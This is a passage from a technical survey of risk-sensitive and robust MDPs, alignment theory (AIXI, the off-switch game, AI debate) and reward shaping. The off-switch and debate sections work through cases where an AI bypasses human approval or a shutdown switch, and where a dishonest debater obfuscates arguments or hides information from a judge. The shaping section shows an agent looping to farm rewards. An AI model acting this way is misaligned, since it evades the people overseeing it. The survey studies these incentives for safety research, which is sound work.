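In all three cases the agent is in state 1 with a risk level of 0.5, but each case requires a different action. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level therefore cannot be optimal for all three starting levels, whatever algorithm produces it.

Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. They still see some value in the approach, because a grid from 0 to 1 suits any problem, whatever the size of its rewards. At α = 0.5, one policy chooses the moderate gamble and the method correctly values it at 50, but the search selects the policy with the false value of 100. Godbout and Durand leave open whether a correctly valued, optimal policy exists for every problem and starting level.

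### Methods that survive

An older method tracks the reward collected so far instead of a risk level. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott described a version in 2011. It relies on another formula for CVaR, the highest value over all targets *z* of

*z* − (average shortfall below *z*) / α.

For a fixed target, minimising the average shortfall is an ordinary MDP problem once the state includes the accumulated reward. The designer then looks for the best target. Both steps maximise the same quantity, so their order does not matter.

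In the example with one gamble, the best target is 10. An agent that gambles falls short of it by 60 in 20 per cent of runs, an average of 12, which gives 10 − 12/0.5 = −14. An agent that plays safe falls short by 10 in half its runs, an average of 5, which gives 10 − 5/0.5 = 0. The answer is 0, which is correct. As with spending budgets, the augmented problem can be very large, and the designer has to solve it again for each α.

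A recursion over risk levels does work for value-at-risk (VaR), the highest amount that the agent falls short of in at most a share α of runs. The planner divides the permitted failures among the states in the way that gives the highest result. With α = 0.3 in the same example, the agent can gamble in state 1, because losing gambles use up only 0.2 of the 0.3 allowed. Every other run earns at least 10, so the VaR is 10, compared with 0 for playing safe. Hau and colleagues explain that maximizing over divisions and maximizing over policies can be done in either order without creating a gap.

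But VaR is a poor substitute when the size of a disaster matters. If the gamble lost 50 million instead of 50, its VaR at this level would still be 10.

Hau and colleagues also had to repair an earlier version of the VaR method, by Xiaocheng Li, Huaiyang Zhong and Margaret Brandeau. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, any number from 0 to 1 is a median. Li's group defined their objective by the lowest such number, but their recursion gives the highest. Replacing "at most" with "less than" in one condition produces a correct theorem for the lowest.

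Entropic value-at-risk, a relative of CVaR, is the lowest expected reward an opponent can cause by replacing the true probabilities with any others whose KL divergence from them is at most −ln α. In 2022, Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai published a recursion for computing it that is wrong even for a fixed policy. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is 0.75, their recursion gives 1/3, but the true value is about 0.14. Hau and colleagues found a correct formula for fixed policies, but it fails when used to choose a policy.

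### Robust MDPs and rectangularity

CVaR guards against bad luck when the transition probabilities are known, whereas a robust MDP guards against errors in those probabilities. The designer specifies an uncertainty set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent maximises its return under the worst of them, much as robust control does for sets of plants. A typical set contains all distributions within a certain distance of an estimate. Early work dates from 1973, but most research followed two papers of 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

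The guarantee depends on whether the set contains the true probabilities. If a designer builds the set from data using a procedure that captures them 95 per cent of the time, the computed worst-case return is a valid lower limit at least 95 per cent of the time.

General robust MDPs lack most of the convenient properties of ordinary ones. Grand-Clément shows this with an example in which one unknown probability *p*, anywhere from 0 to 1, affects two states. In the first state, the agent's best action earns 1 with probability 1 − *p*. In the second, the agent can pass and earn 0, or bet, which wins 1 with probability *p* and loses 1 otherwise. Only the first reward counts.

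If the agent always starts in the second state, the opponent sets *p* to 0, so the agent should pass. If it is equally likely to start in either state, always passing in the second state guarantees it nothing, because the opponent can set *p* to 1. Betting half the time there earns it 1/4 on average whatever *p* is, because any change in *p* that lowers its earnings from one starting state raises them equally from the other. The best behaviour in the second state depends on where the agent might have started, so no policy is optimal for every starting distribution.

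Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues, in which the agent has no choices and earns a reward in only one state of a network. An opponent picks the transition probabilities to keep the process away from that state for as long as possible. The probabilities leading into each state, like those leading out of it, must add up to 1. The opponent's best possible result is a tour that visits every other state once before returning to the reward. Deciding whether the network contains such a tour is a well-known NP-hard problem.

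Researchers avoid these difficulties by assuming rectangularity, meaning that the opponent's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. The basic version is s-rectangularity, and under the stronger sa-rectangularity the opponent also chooses separately for each action. The worst case then splits into a separate problem for each state, and a Bellman equation holds again, with a minimum over transition probabilities inside the maximum over actions.

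For discounted rewards, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal if the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular and compact, which here means that it includes its boundary. If the set is only s-rectangular, it must also be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Some stationary policy is then still optimal, but it may have to randomise.

The stronger assumption can make a plan far too pessimistic. In the Start and Goal example, where the same *p* applies to both actions, a randomising agent can guarantee roughly 0.85. If the opponent could choose *p* separately for each action, it could make both fail every time, and the guarantee would be 0.

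### When it pays to learn

Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows what happens without the requirement that the set be convex. From the starting state, each of two actions leads to a good state or a bad one. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. The agent knows only that *p* is 0 or 1. If *p* is 1, action 1 always leads to the good state and action 2 to the bad one. If *p* is 0, the outcomes are swapped.

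A stationary policy that plays action 1 with probability *x* reaches the good state in a share *x* of its attempts if *p* is 1, and 1 − *x* if *p* is 0. Setting *x* = 1/2 maximizes the worst-case share. Since each attempt takes two steps, the agent then earns 0.25 per step in the long run. Varying *x* over time does not help, because the two shares add up to 1 for any policy that ignores past results, so the smaller is at most 1/2.

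A policy with memory can choose its first action at random and observe the next state. That one transition reveals *p*, so the agent can go to the good state every time afterwards and earn 0.5 per step, the maximum possible. With discounting at γ = 0.9, this policy has a return of about 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best stationary policy.

Only one state has uncertain transitions here, so the set is s-rectangular. The stationary-policy theorem does not apply because *p* can only be 0 or 1. If *p* could be any number from 0 to 1, the opponent would choose 1/2. Both actions would then lead to the good state half the time, and the agent would have nothing useful to learn.

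### Long-run averages and Blackwell optimality

Researchers had also studied the long-run average reward in robust MDPs. Following the discounted theory, they considered only stationary policies, but they had not proved that no other policy could do better. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) justified this restriction for compact sa-rectangular uncertainty sets by proving that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal.

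Under s-rectangularity, the extension fails even if the uncertainty set is compact and convex. An optimal policy for the average reward may not exist, and if one does, it may need memory.

There may also be no worst case. In a small example from the same paper, the process leaves its starting state with probability *q* at each step, and the opponent chooses *q*. The process then stays forever in either a bad state, where the reward is −1 per step, or a neutral state, where it is 0. The opponent can send at most a share 1 − *q* of departures to the bad state, so the average reward can be as low as −0.9 if *q* is 0.1 and −0.99 if *q* is 0.01. But if *q* is 0, the process never leaves the starting state, where the reward is also 0. The opponent can therefore bring the average as close to −1 as it likes but can never make it equal −1.

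With discounting, this example does have a worst case. For γ = 0.99, it occurs at *q* of about 0.09. As γ approaches 1, the worst *q* approaches 0, where the average reward is 0. A designer who used this limit as the worst case for average reward would therefore end up with a harmless model.

Blackwell optimality, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, is another way to avoid choosing a single discount factor. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Every ordinary finite MDP has such a policy. In the Start and Goal example with *p* = 3/4, "always A" is Blackwell optimal because it is optimal for every γ above 4/9.

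Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that a robust MDP may have no Blackwell optimal policy, which is a policy that is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1, even if its uncertainty set is sa-rectangular and compact. Earlier existence proofs had needed extra conditions, for instance that the set has flat sides and finitely many corners. In the counterexample, the worst-case values of the policies oscillate as γ approaches 1, so no single policy remains optimal.

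The practical effect is limited, because some stationary policy always stays within any chosen tolerance of the optimum once γ is close enough to 1. The policies with this property are exactly those that are optimal for the average reward. Grand-Clément and colleagues also showed that an sa-rectangular model has a Blackwell optimal policy, and so avoids the oscillation, if its uncertainty set is "definable". This roughly means that sufficiently simple functions describe the set. Nearly all the sa-rectangular sets in use are definable, including those based on KL divergence. Definability is not enough in s-rectangular models, where a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist even when the set has flat sides.

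### A fixed opponent and a changing one

In 2025 Wang and Si, in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, worked out when a Bellman equation settles the average-reward problem for s-rectangular sets. In their equation, *g* is the average reward per step and *u*(*s*) measures the advantage of starting in state *s*:

*u*(*s*) = max over action probabilities of min over transition probabilities of the expected value of [reward − *g* + *u*(next state)].

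If the equation has a solution, *g* is the best guaranteed average from every starting state against an opponent that can change the transition probabilities over time. Stationary policies can achieve this average or come arbitrarily close. A solution exists exactly when the gap between the best and worst states' discounted values stays bounded for all discount factors. This holds, for example, if the set of permitted action probabilities is compact and, under any stationary policy of the agent, the opponent can steer the process from any state to any other.

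The exception is an agent with memory that faces an opponent who must choose once and for all. For this case, Wang and Si also consider the equation with the maximum and minimum swapped. When the sets are compact and each side can steer the process between any two states no matter which stationary choice the other makes, a stationary policy is optimal if and only if both equations give the same *g*.

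Grand-Clément's example with the good and bad states meets these conditions. The original equation gives *g* = 0.25 and the exchanged one gives *g* = 0.5, so no stationary policy is optimal. The agent that learns achieves 0.5. The same exchange produced a false value in the CVaR method because an agent there cannot observe the risk level before it acts. In Grand-Clément's example, the opponent's choice is a fact about the world that the agent can learn from a single transition.

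The agent can get the higher value only if *p* is fixed. If *p* can change between attempts, the opponent can wait until the agent has settled on an action and then change *p*. The guaranteed averages per step are as follows:

| Policy | *p* fixed at 0 or 1 | *p* can change between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin on every attempt | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learn from the first transition, then never switch | 0.5 | 0 |

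The uncertainty set is the same in both columns, so specifying the set alone does not determine which policy is safer.

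## Optimality, off-switch and debate results in alignment theory, 2000 to 2026

A robust agent plans for the worst model in its uncertainty set, while a Bayesian agent gives every possible model a probability and maximises its expected reward over all of them. Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, draws heavily on the Bayesian approach. Some of the field's best-known guarantees concern an ideal Bayesian agent, a robot that is unsure what its owner wants, and two AI systems that argue in front of a human judge.

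### Hutter's ideal agent

In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a theoretical agent that knows nothing about its environment except that some computer program could generate it. AIXI gives every such program a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of length. It updates the weights as observations come in and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, a calculation that no computer can carry out in full.

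Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also proved that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy. A related theorem covers pure prediction, where the same weights are used to forecast the next symbol in a sequence. Program length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant.

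According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers conjectured that AIXI would also come to act optimally in any computable environment. Laurent Orseau showed in papers from 2010 and 2013 that it does not always do so. The theorem about its predictions covers only the actions AIXI takes, so a wrong belief about an untried action can last forever.

A small case shows how a Bayesian agent can get stuck. Suppose a familiar action pays 0.6 at every step, while an untried one pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent gives the better case a probability of 0.1, and a single trial would settle the question. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying with the familiar action is worth 6. Trying the other action once, and then keeping whichever is better, is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.86. So the agent never tries it, and if the untried action would in fact have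 paid 1, the agent loses 0.4 per step forever. (With γ = 0.99 it would make the trial.)

The conjecture was an unproved extension from predicting well to acting well.

### Priors that stop the agent from exploring

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed priors under which AIXI performs badly. Their "dogmatic" prior can make it follow almost any computable policy, however poor. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments until the agent departs from the chosen policy, and then gives no reward forever.

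Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. In one version of the prior, the punishing environment has ten times the weight of the usual mixture. The two make identical predictions as long as the agent follows the policy, so no observation during that time changes the ratio of their weights. Departing from the policy is worth at most 1/11 per step on average, even if the usual mixture gives the full reward of 1. AIXI therefore sticks to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.1 per step.

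For example, if the chosen policy predicted only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI would do worse than random guessing, which would get half the bits right. Leike and Hutter's other prior applies to agents with a fixed lifetime. It makes everything the agent observes during that lifetime independent of its actions, so every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a prior under which a version of AIXI with limited computing resources takes no actions at all.

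Dismissing these priors as unnatural is what Lakatos called monster-barring. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind them are unnatural, but they know of no definition that rules them out. One proposal is to accept only languages with short translation programs to and from a reference language, but someone has to choose the reference language first. The dogmatic prior described above also needs a translation program of only 4 bits in one direction, and the program's length in the other direction depends mainly on how complicated the chosen policy is.

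Some Bayesian agents avoid this problem. An agent that maximizes only its next reward predicts sequences well under any such prior, because later punishments don't affect its choices. In MDPs where the agent can always return to any state, a Bayesian agent that plans further and further ahead eventually acts optimally.

### What replaced Pareto optimality

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For example, no other policy does at least as well as doing nothing in every environment and better in some. Such a policy would have to act at some point. It would then do worse in a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing at that point and 0 forever to one that acts.

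Hutter's theorem is true and its assumptions hold, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. It is about as informative as the polyhedron formula would be if a polyhedron were defined as anything that satisfies the formula. This case doesn't fit any of the three kinds of failure.

Another of Hutter's theorems has an unmet assumption. It promises that a Bayesian agent will approach the best possible value in every environment of a class, provided that some single policy can do so. In the class of all computable environments, no policy can. Leike and Hutter reviewed the other proposed standards:

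| Standard | What it requires | Status for all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets it |
| Legg–Hutter intelligence | The highest average reward over all environments, weighted by a prior | The winner depends on the prior |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero | No policy meets it |
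| Weak asymptotic optimality | The shortfall, averaged over time, shrinks to zero | Some policies meet it, but AIXI does not |

AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score by definition if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Under a different prior, AIXI can score close to zero, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) meets the last standard by adding deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again.

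Leike and Hutter were not convinced that weak asymptotic optimality is the right goal. An agent can achieve it by walking into a trap, a part of the environment it can never leave and where even the best policy earns almost no reward. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. That seems a serious objection to using this standard for safety. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of prior, and they left open what a good standard would be.

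### The off-switch game

An agent that takes its reward function for granted usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue its objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what changes if a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is.

The robot is considering one action. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the switch. Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 with equal probability, and only the human knows which.

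| Robot's choice | Action worth +10 | Action worth −8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | 10 | 0 | 5 |

A rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting gives the better of the first two rows in every column. The average for waiting is therefore at least as high as the average of either row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general, and showed that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot has a reason to defer even without an order to do so, because the human's choice shows whether the action is good.

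For waiting to be better than acting, whether the switch is pressed has to depend on the value of the action. If the switch were triggered at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 and the robot would do better to act.

### Errors by the human or in the robot's model

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

1/2 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 1/2 × 8 × *e* = 5 − 9*e*.

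This falls below 1, the value of acting at once, when *e* exceeds 4/9. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it believes the action has a 0.9 probability of being good, acting is worth 8.2 and waiting is worth 9 − 9.8*e*, so an error rate above about 8 per cent makes it bypass the human. A robot that is certain of the action's value defers only to a human who never errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered some refusals to shut down acceptable. They thought, for example, that it would be irresponsible to offer a toddler an off switch in a self-driving car on the way to preschool. In their model of human error, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five summary statistics.

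A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that underrates its own evidence is less useful to its owner. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

The robot's beliefs also have to be right. In 2018 Ryan Carey gave cases in which errors in the robot's model of the reward remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, a programmer might mistakenly leave the value −8 out of the model. The robot is then sure the action is worth +10. If it thinks the human errs 1 per cent of the time, it values waiting at 9.9 and acting at 10, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 4.91. Carey argued for systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified component instead of on the whole model being correct.

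The 2016 model covers a single decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out the value for itself and then decide. In the example it would earn 5 however often the human errs. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave later showed that asking must also carry no penalty. If the penalty is more than 4 in the first example, or more than 0.8 for the more confident robot, acting at once is better.

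In all of these cases the theorem is true, but it has an unmet assumption.

### When the robot knows something the human does not

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot does. In their smallest example, a human wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following value for both of them:

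| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human must decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. The average value over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

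Under the best plan, the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code. The human again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though they have the same goal, the human is rational and asking carries no penalty. Witsenhausen's two controllers similarly shared an objective but had different information.

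If the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask. One might therefore expect a better-informed human to receive more deference, but Garber and colleagues found a case in which the opposite happens. It has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
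|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by asking every time, which earns 1 on average. If the human sees the whole number and is asked about every piece of code, the human will refuse on version 1.0 and agree on 1.1. That is right for code B but wrong for code A. The assistant therefore does best by running code A without asking and asking only about code B. This earns 4/3 on average, compared with 7/6 for always asking.

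Communication can have the same effect. If the assistant can describe everything it has seen, it can always defer. But when the assistant and the human can exchange only a few different messages, giving the assistant one more possible message can take it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases occur in practice. They also kept several idealised assumptions, including a rational human, free feedback, a shared payoff and a single round. The assistant bypasses the human only to increase their shared payoff, but they still see this as a problem because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so the plan with the highest payoff is not always the one people would want.

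The original theorem, which assumes a human who knows everything the robot knows, still holds. But shared goals and some uncertainty are not enough to make a robot defer in general. That belief extended the theorem, without proof, to humans who don't know everything the robot knows.

### What debate promises

In the off-switch game, the human has to judge a proposed action, which may be too hard for complicated work such as a large piece of software. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other while a human decides which gave the most true and useful information.

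The debate theorem comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single written proof can settle problems in the class NP. If the judge instead watches a debate in which both sides play optimally, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

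A debate achieves this by following only one path through a huge argument. Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, down to a million basic facts. At each level, the critic picks a subclaim it believes is false, and the debate continues on that subclaim alone. The judge has to check only one fact at the end. If the main claim is false, a perfect critic can find a false subclaim at every level.

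In a first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters competed to convince it. Irving and colleagues cautioned that whether debate works in practice also depends on empirical questions about people and the tasks.

### Obfuscated arguments

A perfect critic may need an infeasible amount of computation. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one, even if both know there is one.

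*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors, and ordinary computers have no known efficient way to find them. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the number's square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The critic can use the fast test to confirm that the debater is lying, but can only guess which range to challenge. If the debater divides each challenged range into ten again, the critic has a one in a million chance of picking the false claim in all of the first six rounds.

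The 2018 theorem is true, but real debaters do not meet its assumption of optimal play. An earlier response, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. A programmer, for instance, would have to document every part of the code in advance instead of defending only the parts that the critic questions.

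### Prover–estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the short debates but gives the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how the subclaims depend on one another.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, the human judges it directly.

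In each round before the last, the protocol compares the estimate for the current claim with what the estimates for its subclaims imply. In the last round, it compares the estimate with the human's judgement. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it named and loses if they differ in the other direction, with stakes that rise each round.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the prime-number example, it can give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, and add that exactly one of the ten claims is false. Together these estimates correctly imply that the number is not prime. If the prover picks a range at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it calls the estimate too high.

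Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any prover there is an estimator that limits what the prover can gain by lying and needs only moderately more computation than the prover. They also proved that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward against any estimator if the prover has the right answer to every subclaim and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates for the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the main claim.

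Without stability, a dishonest estimator could split one big lie into many small ones. Suppose a true claim depends on all of 100 subclaims being true. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99 per cent probability of being true and insist that exactly one is false. This rejects the claim outright, although each estimate is off by only one percentage point.

An argument that needs only a majority of its subclaims is more stable than one that needs them all. If nine true subclaims each have an estimate that is off by 1 per cent, the error about the main claim can reach 9 per cent when the argument needs all nine, but is at most 1.8 per cent when it needs any five, because five subclaims would have to fail together. These factors of 9 and 1.8 compound over six rounds, so training would need very roughly 530,000 debates in the first case and 34 in the second before the rewards clearly differed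 between honest and dishonest provers.

### The conditions on the new theorem

An unstable argument does not directly threaten safety, because the estimator can still defeat a false claim. It does make the protocol less useful, since an honest prover may also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a designer can make an argument stable by taking a vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check. For mathematical claims, where one false step ruins the argument, they suggest that debaters could instead give machine-checkable proofs.

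The order of the choices matters here too, because the theorem guarantees a suitable estimator for each prover but not a single estimator that works against all provers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. Their proof shows that the estimator exists, but nobody can run the procedure it uses to build one, because each step requires the correct answers. Training might therefore not find the estimator. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

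In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclosed that the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error, which they have since fixed. This is the closest case in this area to a false theorem. The other changes from the 2018 theorem are a good example of lemma-incorporation, since they turn the hidden assumption of unlimited computation into explicit conditions on the debaters and their arguments.

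Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post. The problem there was to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones that are also long and fragile, which a protocol that rejects both does not do. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in the human experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that the question needs more experiments and said that most later studies had been too weak to detect the problem.

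In the same discussion, Irving added that the estimator must have much the same knowledge as the prover, for example because both are copies of one model. A stronger or very different prover could steer the debate in ways that the estimator can't defend against.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents on the protocol, using reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but still present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, outlines how theorems and experiments of this kind could together support the claim that a system is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think their theorem is useful for such a safety case but that many gaps remain, including consistent biases in human judgement and information that debaters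 might hide in their subclaims.

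## What the theory of reward and preference training promises, 1999 to 2026

Off-switches and debates give people a chance to correct a system whose objective may be wrong. Developers also try to get the objective right from the start, by writing a reward or by training a model to predict human judgements. In both cases they need to know which changes to a reward are harmless. The oldest theorem on this question has held up well.

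### Potential-based shaping

A program learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so programmers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

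Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move along the row earns −1, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. Suppose the programmer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward along the row. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip. Without discounting, it earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

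The slides present a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The programmer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3. The total reward for a round trip is −2, as it was before shaping.

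The proof works because the added terms cancel. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Over an endless discounted run, only −Φ(starting state) remains. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given state by the same amount, so the policies keep their order and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based term can make a suboptimal policy look best in some MDP. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential-based terms are still the only safe ones to add even if the guarantee only has to hold for a much smaller set of transition probabilities. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this shaping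 makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates, so the shaping affects where learning starts without changing which policies are optimal.

### Episode endings and arbitrary advice

The cancellation can fail if the run stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the first goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

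In an endless process, the agent would stay in the first goal and gradually lose the bonus. With γ = 0.9, it would receive 900 on arrival and then lose 100 at every later step, for a discounted loss of exactly 900. If the program ends the episode at the goal, the agent avoids those losses. This is an unmet assumption, and the remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, including when a time limit cuts it short. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping only the shaping reward for the last move, but that doesn't help if the states just before the goals also have misleading potentials.

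A later extension of the theorem was false. Advice is often easier to give as a plain reward ("+1 for moving right or down") than as a potential. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method that learns a potential from any such advice during training, and claimed that it never changes the optimal policy if the potential starts at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, refuted the claim in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020).

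The method adjusts the potential until γΦ(next) − Φ(current) equals the advice. Once they are equal, the agent is maximising the original reward plus the advice, the same mistake that sent the bicycle in circles. The 2015 experiments used only good advice, so they did not expose the error. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but in their tests the corrected method no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice at first, then reduces the bias to zero.

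### Goals that no reward expresses

Shaping theorems assume that the original reward describes the task correctly. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that such a reward always exists, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current move. They considered several kinds of task, such as a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of policies, and proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is to pick any direction on a grid and keep moving in it.

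A smaller case shows why. Suppose a process alternates between two states whatever the agent does, and the agent has two actions and should take a different one in each state. A policy's value is one number for its choice in the first state plus another for its choice in the second. Between them, the two acceptable policies take each action once in each state. So do the two unacceptable policies, so both pairs have the same total value. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones.

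State augmentation solves this problem, as it did for spending budgets. If the second state records what the agent did in the first, a reward for doing something different is enough. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient test, based on linear programming, that constructs a suitable reward for a task or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, so the problem is not limited to contrived cases. The designer also has to know the environment, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

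### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exact conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including lotteries over histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms:

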